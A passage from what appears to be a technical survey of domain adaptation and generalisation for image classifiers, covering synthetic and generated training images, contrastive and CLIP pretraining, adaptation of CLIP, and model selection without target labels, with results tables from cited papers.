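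All the VisDA scores above come from pretrained networks. Measuring how much pretraining contributes would require running the same adaptation method with and without it, but a result for CLIP suggests that the contribution can be large. *Unified modality separation* (2025) lists 82.0% on VisDA-2017 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone and no adaptation, which is within a point of SHOT. CLIP needed no renderings, only captioned images from the web. High scores on VisDA-2017 therefore don't show that a classifier can learn to recognise real objects from renderings alone.

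### Randomised rendering and image translation

Making renderings more varied, instead of more realistic, can prepare a classifier for photographs. Randomised rendering draws the textures, lights, camera positions and backgrounds at random for each image. If most buses in the 3D models are red and most cars are grey, a classifier could use colour to tell them apart and would then mislabel a red car. When every vehicle gets a random colour, colour no longer predicts the class, so training favours features such as the outline. A real photograph may then differ from the renderings no more than they differ from each other.

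Randomising also removes cues that are useful in real images, such as the yellow of a school bus, and it can't add shapes that the 3D models lack. An unadapted CompNet trained on the randomised UDAParts renderings did far better on fully visible real vehicles than the source-only models did on VisDA-2017. But the classes and test photographs also differ, so randomisation may not be the reason.

Image translation instead changes the renderings to look like the target images. Usually, one network, the translator, repaints labelled renderings, while a discriminator learns to tell them from unlabelled photographs. The translator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as photographs, and the classifier then trains on the repainted images with their original labels. Often a second translator learns to recover the original rendering from the repainted one, which makes the first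 less likely to remove the object.

Adversarial image translation is feature matching applied to pixels, and it can fail in the same way when the class proportions differ. If cars are more common among the photographs than among the renderings, a translator that fools the discriminator completely has to turn some buses into cars, which keep the label "bus". Requiring a second translator to recover the original image doesn't prevent this, because it can learn to turn those cars back into buses.

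Real images can also be translated to look synthetic. The winners of VisDA's separate task of labelling every pixel in street scenes made the real images look more like the computer-game images used for training. Their full system, which also aligned features and combined several networks, scored 47.5, compared with 25.9 for a basic source-only model. *Generate To Adapt* uses an image generator only during training. The generator has to produce source-like images from the features of both domains, which pushes the backbone to produce similar features for the two domains.

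### A training set from class names

Text-to-image models need neither 3D models nor a renderer. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a prompt such as "bus", and the class in the prompt becomes the picture's label. At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt and combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

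The guidance scale s controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. If the predictions for one pixel are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, s = 7.5 gives 0.95 and s = 2 gives 0.4. A high scale makes the class easy to recognise but the images more alike.

*Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) replaced ImageNet's training photographs with images from Stable Diffusion, keeping the number of images per class the same. Using only class names as prompts gave some images the wrong label. "Papillon" produced butterflies, although the ImageNet class is a breed of dog. Adding a dictionary definition to the prompt fixed the worst cases. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on real test images from 100 classes. ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of sketches.

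| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 87.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Class name, s = 7.5 | 43.1% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 8.8% |
| Class name, s = 2 | 63.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| Name and definition, s = 2 | 64.8% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 14.0% |
| The same, 50 times as many images | 73.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |

Lowering the guidance scale helped far more than improving the prompt. On sketches and other renditions, some classifiers trained on generated images beat those trained on real photographs. Adding definitions to the prompts reduced accuracy on both test sets, possibly because a class name alone sometimes produces illustrations, as Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed for "pirate ship". The success on sketches may therefore come partly from drawings in the generated training set.

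With all 1,000 classes, the generated images lost this advantage. Training on them gave 42.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 16.6% on sketches, compared with 76.1% and 24.1% for real photographs. But the features were much better than one would expect from these scores. Keeping the best backbone and training a new last layer on real labelled photographs gave 70.4% on ImageNet.

### Does generating more images help?

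Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, compared 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale. They found that the classifier's loss on real images falls roughly as

loss ∝ (1 ÷ number of training images)^k

up to about four million images. To illustrate, doubling the training set lowers the loss by 19% if k is 0.3 but by only 7% if k is 0.1. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, k was smaller for generated images than for real ones in every setting they plotted. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch the difference narrowed, and large enough generated sets overtook the real photographs.

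They attribute the poor scaling mainly to classes that the generators cannot draw correctly, since more pictures of the wrong object don't help. k was larger for classes whose pictures a pretrained classifier could recognise. Diversity within a class hardly predicted k, although across the 54 combinations, good results required images that were both recognisable and varied.

Prompts affect accuracy at every training-set size. With only class names as prompts, increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 16 million raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 44% to 51%. With captions added to the prompts, the same increase raised it from 50% to 60%. However, a captioning model had written those captions for ImageNet's real training photographs, so this result depends on having the photographs that the generated images are supposed to replace.

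### Robustness of classifiers trained on generated images

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam et al., 2024) tested such models on ten kinds of corruption, five of them from ImageNet-C.

| Model | Training images | Uncorrupted | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1% | 53.0% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 34% |
| Vision transformer | Real | 76.8% | 53.6% | 70% |
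| Vision transformer | Generated | 51.0% | 25.4% | 50% |
| CLIP | Real | 68.3% | 45.6% | 67% |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 43% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that real collections contain some noisy and blurred photographs, while generated images are clean. Training recipes may explain part of the difference for ResNet-50, since the version trained on real images scores four points higher than one with basic training. But the pattern also holds for CLIP, and training CLIP on a mixture of real and generated images removed the weakness.

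Unusual surroundings reduced accuracy less consistently. On photographs with two uncommon attributes, such as an odd location and odd weather, the ResNet-50 trained on generated images kept 44% of its accuracy, while the one trained on photographs kept 39%. With CLIP, the model trained on generated images kept 54% and the one trained on photographs kept 63%. The models trained on generated images also tended to classify by shape more than texture, yet they handled corrupted images poorly, which is further evidence that relying on shape doesn't guarantee robustness.

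### Retrieving the generator's own training images

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. One could search that collection for real pictures of an aircraft type instead of generating synthetic ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* by fine-tuning a CLIP model for five tasks. They retrieved images whose captions contained a class name or whose CLIP features resembled those of a class description. They kept the 30% of each kind of image that best matched their labels, and removed copies of the test images from the retrieved set.

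Retrieved images matched or outperformed generated ones on every task. For aircraft types, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. These figures come from a last layer trained on the task's real labels. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

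To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images kept the content of the photographs but had the generator's artefacts. On aircraft, even weak artefacts reduced accuracy. But classifiers trained on images with fairly strong artefacts still performed better than those trained on fully generated images, so errors in content matter too. For example, generated Airbus A320s often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

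A generator can't contain more information about its training images than the images themselves, but it can combine what it has learned in new ways. It might draw a particular bus in a snowstorm even if nobody has photographed that bus in snow. Geng and colleagues suggested generating such missing combinations but did not test whether generated images improve robustness to domain shift, where they might be most useful.

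### Newer generators, worse training sets

Generators that produce better-looking images have not solved these problems. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to produce 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy. The table shows results for six of the generators, with class names as prompts.

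| Generator | Release | Real photographs | Its own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newest generator gives the worst classifier, though the decline isn't steady. Its images are so uniform that they are easy to classify, and a classifier trained on them learns little about real variation. Testing on generated images, like those of CNS-Bench, could therefore greatly overstate the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on pictures from the same generator.

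Fine detail is a second problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images and decodes them at the end. Compressing and decoding the real training photographs alone lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers that saw only high spatial frequencies. Detailed captions made the generated sets more varied, especially for newer models, but hardly improved their textures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 throughout, but Fan and colleagues had found that the best scale differs between generators, so some of the newer ones might do better with a different scale.

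Other recent work changes how existing generators are used. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier until its accuracy stops rising, then steers the generator towards images on which the classifier's predictions have high entropy. On ImageNet, this beat earlier results with an eighth as many generated images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it also beat training on real photographs, by up to 15%. However, the method still needs real labels, because it decides when to add images by checking accuracy on real labelled photographs.

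*Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) fine-tunes the generator on each dataset before producing training images. In several cases, the resulting classifiers beat those trained on the real images. This approach can protect privacy because a hospital, for example, needs to share only the generated images, but someone must still have suitable real images for fine-tuning.

Accuracy on generated images is a poor guide to success in any of these approaches. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if the generator misses part of the real distribution, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on generated images and almost always wrong on the part the generator misses. This can happen even when the two distributions are very close, because the classifier may use a tiny artefact to tell generated images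 from real ones and reverse its answers on the real ones. They constructed a network with an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Normally trained networks didn't behave like this, and those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones.

### Has the generator already seen the target?

Even if a classifier trained on generated images has never received an image from the target domain, the generator may have been trained on some. Stable Diffusion's training data contains captioned sketches, cartoons and paintings, and Singh and colleagues suggest that generated images may therefore already capture the distribution of ImageNet-R. A caption such as "sketch of a bus" is also a rough label, so the generator may have learned from something close to labelled target data. Domain generalisation, by definition, allows no target images, so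 success on sketches then reflects the generator's training and doesn't show that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar style.

Whether the generator has already seen images like those in the target domain depends on the target. Drawings are common on the web, but tissue slides from a particular hospital probably are not, and a generator that has never seen such slides may get their details wrong. Earlier exposure is no disadvantage in practice, since someone who needs to classify sketches can use whatever the generator has learned. But it makes the comparison with UDA unfair, because a UDA method that starts from photographs has to learn about sketches from unlabelled examples. A fairer test would train the generator again without sketches, or use a target that has never been online.

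## Pretraining on unlabelled and web-scale images

A backbone can learn about a target domain before it is trained to classify. Given unlabelled sketches, for example, it can first learn features from sketches and photographs together, then learn the classes from labelled photographs. Web-scale pretraining uses hundreds of millions of images collected without a particular target in mind. The resulting models often do well on new domains, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to generalisation and how much to earlier exposure to those domains.

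### Contrastive pretraining on both domains

Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and trains the backbone to give the two copies similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network this way on unlabelled images, then trained it on the labelled source images. The table compares its target accuracy with that of DANN and the self-training method SENTRY, each with the better of two augmentation settings. None of the networks started from ImageNet-pretrained weights.

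| Test | Source-only | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive | Contrastive, extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (40 classes, 12 transfers) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% | – |

Living-17 and Entity-30 are made from ImageNet, with different subtypes of each class in the source and the target. The last column adds unlabelled images from related domains, which the other methods did not have. In the last row, Shen and colleagues used a public model pretrained on CIFAR images. An older adaptation method, Dirt-T, had already reached 75.3% on the same task. Contrastive pretraining is therefore about as good as the best adaptation methods, and clearly better only on Entity-30. Some of the benefit comes from the strong alterations,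 which raised even the source-only model's accuracy on DomainNet from 26.7% to 37.7%.

Domains remain distinguishable after contrastive pretraining. On DomainNet, a classifier trained to tell two domains apart from the features had an error rate of 7.5% with contrastive pretraining and 13.6% with DANN. With the contrastive features, two domains were about as easy to separate as two classes.

Shen and colleagues explain why such features can still transfer, using four kinds of image: sketches of clocks, sketches of butterflies, photographs of clocks and photographs of butterflies. Only the sketches have labels. A crop may keep just 8% of an image, and removing the colour can make a photograph look like a sketch, so an altered copy can resemble a different kind of image from the original. Suppose that when one copy looks like a clock sketch, the other copy from the same image looks like

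- another clock sketch in 64% of pairs,
- a clock photograph in 16%,
- a butterfly sketch in 12%,
- a butterfly photograph in 8%,

and that the other three kinds behave in the same way. A feature can split the four kinds into two halves by class, by domain, or crosswise, with clock sketches and butterfly photographs on one side. Training favours splits that keep pairs together. The share of pairs kept together minus the share separated is 60 points for class (64 + 16 − 12 − 8), 52 for domain and 44 for the crosswise split. If the backbone has room for two of these features, it learns class and domain.

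A head trained on the sketches then has to use the class feature, because the domain feature is the same for every sketch. The class feature works on photographs too, so the head classifies them correctly even though the two domains remain completely separate.

This depends on alterations being less likely to change both class and domain than either one alone. If the last three shares were 8%, 16% and 12%, the crosswise split would score 52 and class 44, so the backbone would learn the crosswise split instead of class. A head trained on sketches would then get every photograph wrong. Contrastive pretraining can therefore swap the classes, just as feature matching can, and ruling this out requires target labels.

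To check the condition on real images, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two kinds of altered image apart and treated a higher error as a sign of a closer connection. On DomainNet, the condition held narrowly, with an average error of 27.4% when only the domain differed, 32.9% when only the class differed and 25.1% when both did. A formula based on these errors explained 78% of the variation in accuracy, although it had two fitted parameters and covered only 12 transfers. More convincing evidence comes from Living-17, where pretraining only on images whose domain was easy to recognise gave 4 to 16 points lower target accuracy than pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Images that could belong to either domain therefore seem to provide the connection.

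### How CLIP classifies from text

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of pairs of altered images. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for text. For each image in a batch, the training loss is

−log [exp(s(own caption) ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all captions in the batch of exp(s(caption) ÷ τ)]

where s is the cosine similarity between the image and a caption, and τ is a temperature. A matching loss makes each caption pick out its own image. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million pairs.

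CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with one prompt per class, using the prompts' text vectors in place of a trained head. The earlier formula, with the class prompts replacing the captions, gives the class probabilities. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the bus prompt and 0.25 to the car prompt, and τ is 0.01, the scores differ by 3 and "bus" gets a probability of 95%.

### Accuracy on the line

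One of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. We can judge whether this drop is small by comparing it with the drop for other networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted test sets too, and the relationship is often close to a straight line once each accuracy x is converted to log odds, ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). Miller and colleagues called this "accuracy on the line" in 2021.

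Taori and colleagues had used the relationship in 2020 to define effective robustness, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, adopted to study CLIP:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line predicts

Fang and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained networks typically lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Suppose a standard network scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that also scores 75% on ImageNet but 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

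A better standard network would not necessarily have any effective robustness. The first network's accuracy falls from 75% on ImageNet to 63% on ImageNetV2, a drop in log odds from 1.10 to 0.53, or 0.57. If the drop is the same at every accuracy, the line predicts 76% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 85% on ImageNet. A network that matched this prediction would score 13 points higher on ImageNetV2 than the first network but have no effective robustness.

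Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. If a change lowered the first network's scores to 50% and 45%, its effective robustness would be 9 points, because the line predicts only 36%. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, therefore also require relative robustness, meaning that accuracy on the shifted test must rise, whereas here it falls by 18 points. They also point to contrary evidence on whether tumour slides from different hospitals follow a line at all, so effective robustness may mean little there.

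### Why CLIP stood above the line

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, prompts for classification, and the contrastive loss.

Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the source of CLIP's robustness, because training on random subsets lowers a network's accuracy but keeps it on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy under shift. To test whether the captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with class labels. Learning from text did not make the networks more robust. They also pretrained a network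 on 15 million web images without text, then trained it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network did about as well as one trained with CLIP, even though it used no language model. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution.

Diverse pretraining images may help because they teach features that work in unfamiliar domains, or simply because they include the test domains. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of those least similar to anything in LAION.

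They then retrained CLIP from scratch without the LAION images closest to the test set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one, so the remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
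|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million from LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Without 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

The line predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a network with 68.3% on ImageNet. CLIP still scored 44.8% without the close matches, an effective robustness of about 31 points. Its effective robustness with them was about 36 points, so they account for roughly 5 points.

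However, this filter removes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles a test image. Sketches of other animals, and unusual sketches of dogs, stay in the collection and can still teach the network what sketches look like. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left by the strictest filter, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

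They therefore filtered by domain instead of similarity:

1. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain really belonged to it.
3. They applied the classifiers to 200 million LAION images, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They discarded the rest.
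4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several contained at least 5% of images from the wrong domain.

CLIP models trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions than expected from CLIP's earlier results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that in-domain examples explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation. The filter has 98% precision, so about a million of the 57 million images may not be natural, and even these models may have seen some renditions. Training on fewer images would also lower accuracy, but based on the earlier findings it should not lower effective robustness.

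The two studies are compatible, since a network that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one. They also agree with Fang and colleagues that the training distribution matters most. But they lead to different predictions for a style that is absent from the web. CLIP's robustness should extend to that style if the robustness comes from generally better features, but may not if it comes from the 12 million renditions. LAION-C applies the same reasoning to corruptions.

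The argument about style does not cover ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. LAION is no closer than ImageNet to the photographs in these test sets, and removing close matches hardly changed accuracy on them. General-purpose chat models that accept images are even harder to assess, because companies rarely publish their training data. Two such models from 2024 scored well below the best vision model on LAION-C.

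### Fine-tuning and averaged weights

Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled source images raises source accuracy, but Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that a loss computed only on photographs does nothing to preserve features that matter for sketches.

A method called LP-FT tries to limit the damage by training the new head first, with the backbone frozen, and then the whole network. Training the whole network from the start would change the backbone more than necessary, because a random head makes large errors at first.

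WiSE-FT instead combines the original model with the fine-tuned one by averaging their weights:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The averaged network takes no longer to run than either of the original two. Averaging works here because one network started from the other, so their weights still correspond. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Users can't determine the best α for the target without target labels, so they often choose 0.5.

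Singh and colleagues compared these and other methods on camera-trap pictures from new locations and tumour slides from new hospitals. They varied the number of labelled source images from a few thousand to the full training set. On the camera-trap pictures, WiSE-FT was the only method that significantly improved CLIP's robustness with both few and many labels. On the slides, most methods helped with the full training set but failed at one or more of the smaller sizes, while WiSE-FT with CLIP did not fail at any of them. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the benefits were less consistent.

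### Adapting CLIP with unlabelled images

CLIP has changed the baseline for source-free adaptation. The table compares unadapted CLIP with SHOT, which starts from a source-trained network, and with DSSG, which Xiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Dual-Stream Semantic Guidance with Prototype Anchor Calibration for Source-Fully-Free Adaptation*. All three use vision transformers of the same size.

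| Test | SHOT | CLIP, unadapted | CLIP with DSSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | 91.4% | 78.6% | 94.4% |
| Office-Home | 78.1% | 83.2% | 92.8% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 71.4% | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| VisDA-2017 | – | 88.0% | 92.0% |

On Office-Home and Mini-DomainNet, CLIP beats SHOT without using any images from either domain for adaptation. Both benchmarks include clip art, and Mini-DomainNet also has paintings and sketches, all of which are common on the web. SHOT is ahead on Office31, where two of the three domains are so similar that SHOT transfers between them with 99–100% accuracy.

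DSSG uses neither source images nor a source model. It changes both of CLIP's networks:

1. Another vision-language model, BLIP-3, describes each target image in one sentence.
2. CLIP's contrastive loss matches the images with these descriptions, which trains both networks on the target domain.
3. The class prompts, converted to vectors by the updated text network, provide pseudo-labels.
4. A new head learns from the confident pseudo-labels, using the features of both the image and its description.

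The descriptions are crucial for some networks. When Xiang and colleagues removed the loss in step 2, accuracy on VisDA-2017 with a ResNet-101 fell from 89.7% to 10.4%, barely above guessing among 12 classes. But the descriptions also make the gains harder to interpret. BLIP-3's sentence may name the object, and the head receives that sentence when it classifies, so some of the improvement may come from BLIP-3 and not from adapting CLIP. An earlier method that also used descriptions reached 90.7% on Office-Home.

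Gains also vary by class. On VisDA-2017, DSSG raised the vision transformer's accuracy on plants from 78.3% to 93.0% and on trucks from 64.8% to 71.5%, but lowered it on buses from 93.9% to 92.4%. Xiang and colleagues report accuracy after the last training round instead of the best one, which avoids one form of oracle selection.

A second approach keeps the source-trained model and uses CLIP as its teacher. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DIFO++, which alternates between two steps. It first adjusts CLIP's prompts while keeping CLIP's weights frozen, then trains the source model to agree with the adjusted CLIP, with particular emphasis on ambiguous images.

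DIFO++ adjusts the prompts by maximising the mutual information between the two models' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Like SHOT's information maximisation, this objective does not reward assigning every image to the same class. Average accuracy on three tests fell from 89.3% to 82.8% when mutual information was replaced with a loss that pulls one model's probabilities towards the other's.

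DIFO++ beat unadapted CLIP by 13.0 points on Office31, 8.4 on Office-Home, 7.6 on VisDA-2017 and 5.6 on a 126-class version of DomainNet. Simply averaging the predictions of CLIP and the source model gained up to 7.2 points on the other tests but lost 0.9 on VisDA-2017, where the source model is weak. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DIFO++ needs access to the vision-language model's internals, which rules out models available only through an online service. When adapted to the Office-Home domains one after another, DIFO++ also lost between 10% and 19% of its accuracy on the original source domain, averaged over the later steps.

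### Small gains at test time

Adapting CLIP during testing has brought smaller improvements. Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, compare several methods on a mid-sized CLIP transformer. TPT adjusts the prompt for each test image, while TDA leaves the model unchanged and corrects its predictions using features stored from earlier test images.

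| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.7% | 59.8% | 75.4% | 44.1% | 58.5% |
| TPT | 53.0% | 63.2% | 77.0% | 47.9% | 60.3% |
| TDA, standard prompt | 55.4% | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 59.4% |
| TDA, hand-written prompts | 60.1% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

With the standard prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, TDA gains only 0.9 points over unadapted CLIP. Better prompts add another 4.6 points. Comparing an adapted model that uses hand-written prompts with an unadapted model that uses the standard prompt would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of adaptation. TPT does worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-A, perhaps because confident predictions are less reliable on these hard images.

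### Specialised images and fine distinctions

CLIP's weaknesses are clearest on classes that web captions rarely name precisely. Yan and Wang (2026), in *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, train only the image network's normalisation parameters and the class vectors obtained from the prompts. For each class, their method starts with the five images whose top score exceeds the second by the most, then adds five more in each round, up to 100. A moving-average teacher supplies the pseudo-labels. The table compares this method with UPL, which learns prompts, and LaFTer, which trains the image network, all starting from one of the smaller CLIP models.

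| Test images | Unadapted | UPL | LaFTer | Yan and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 18.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% | 22.9% |
| Textures | 44.4% | 45.4% | 50.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 67.4% | 69.8% | 74.1% |
| Dishes of food | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 84.8% |
| Breeds of pet | 87.5% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 91.3% | 94.6% | 96.0% |

Both older methods sometimes do worse than no adaptation. Yan and Wang's method improves every score, by 13 points on textures but only 4 on aircraft and 1.5 on food. On aircraft, four out of five initial predictions are wrong, so the method has few correct pseudo-labels to learn from. Self-training failed on quick drawings for the same reason. Yan and Wang took the other methods' results from an earlier paper, where the prompts may have differed, so small differences between methods mean little.

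Changing the pretraining helps much more with aircraft than adaptation does. SigLIP, a later vision-language model, scores 43.9% before adaptation, compared with 24.9% for a CLIP model of the same size. Yan and Wang's method then raises SigLIP's score to 47.4%. Adaptation seems able to refine only the distinctions that a model has already learned.

Pretraining on more web images does not always produce a better classifier. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO on camera-trap pictures and tumour slides, using the same architecture and limited labelled source data for both. CLIP had learned from about 400 million image–caption pairs, whereas DINO had learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels. DINO was more accurate on both the source and the shifted images, presumably because the web contains few pictures like these with informative captions.

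Without target labels, it is also hard to know whether adapting CLIP has helped. Xiang and colleagues prove that the adapted model's error differs from its teacher's by at most C, which depends on how far the two models' probabilities diverge and can be estimated from unlabelled images. If C is 5 points and the teacher is wrong on 12% of images, the adapted model's error lies between 7% and 17%. If the teacher is wrong on 80%, as CLIP is on aircraft, the error lies between 75% and 85%. Unlabelled images provide an estimate of C but not of the teacher's error, so they are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

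## Choosing and comparing methods without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose. DANN needs a weight for its domain loss, self-training needs a confidence threshold, and both need a learning rate and a stopping point. Suppose three settings of one method give target accuracies of 58%, 66% and 72%, while the source-only model scores 63%. A researcher with target labels can try all three and report 72%, but someone with only unlabelled images can't measure these accuracies and may choose the 58% model, which is less accurate than the source-only model.

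Choosing a model by its target accuracy is called oracle selection, and for years it was normal practice. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. Of the 35 repositories, 30 selected models by their accuracy on all the target labels, and three more used target labels in some other way. Six papers named an established label-free method, but the code for five of them used oracle selection.

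### Published gains and retested gains

Musgrave and colleagues then retested methods from 20 papers under equal conditions, still with oracle selection. For each method and transfer, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and trained four more models with the best combination. The table shows some of the results. STAR is a variant of MCD that draws its classifiers at random.

| Method | Office-Home (12 transfers) | MNIST to MNIST-M |
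|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| STAR | 56.2% | 95.0% |
| ADDA | 59.7% | 84.9% |
| MCD | 61.9% | 94.3% |
| DANN | 65.7% | 93.8% |
| Information maximisation | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| MCC | 69.8% | 63.1% |

On Office-Home, seven methods scored below the source-only model even though their settings were chosen using target labels. The ranking also depends heavily on the data. STAR is among the best methods on the digits but comes last on Office-Home, where MCC leads. MCC gains only five points on the digits.

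The gains in the retest were smaller than the published ones. On the Office-Home transfer with the largest gap, papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 32.5 points over the source-only model and 20.3 over DANN. The largest leads in the retest were 12.7 and 7.9 points. Some of the difference may come from the stricter test, which used a fifth less training data and measured accuracy on target images that the models had not adapted to. Papers also rarely retrain old baselines, so DANN may have looked weak because nobody had retuned it.

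### Three scores that need no target labels

A validator replaces target accuracy with a score that anyone can compute. Musgrave and colleagues tested three.

The information-maximisation (IM) validator is SHOT's loss with the sign reversed, computed over the whole target collection:

IM = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

A high score means confident predictions spread over many classes. Like the loss, it favours equal class proportions, so under label shift it can rank a perfect classifier below a worse one.

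Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), estimates the target loss from labelled source images held back from training. A domain classifier gives each of these images a weight w, which is larger the more the image looks like a target image. In theory the weights average 1. If ℓ is the classification loss on an image,

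DEV = average of wℓ − s × (average of w − 1)

where s is the covariance of wℓ and w divided by the variance of w. The second term corrects for an unlucky sample. If the weighted losses average 0.60, the weights happen to average 1.2 and s is 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.50. Lower is better. Like other reweighting, DEV can't work when the target images resemble no source image. It can also produce enormous values when the weights hardly vary, because s then involves division by almost zero.

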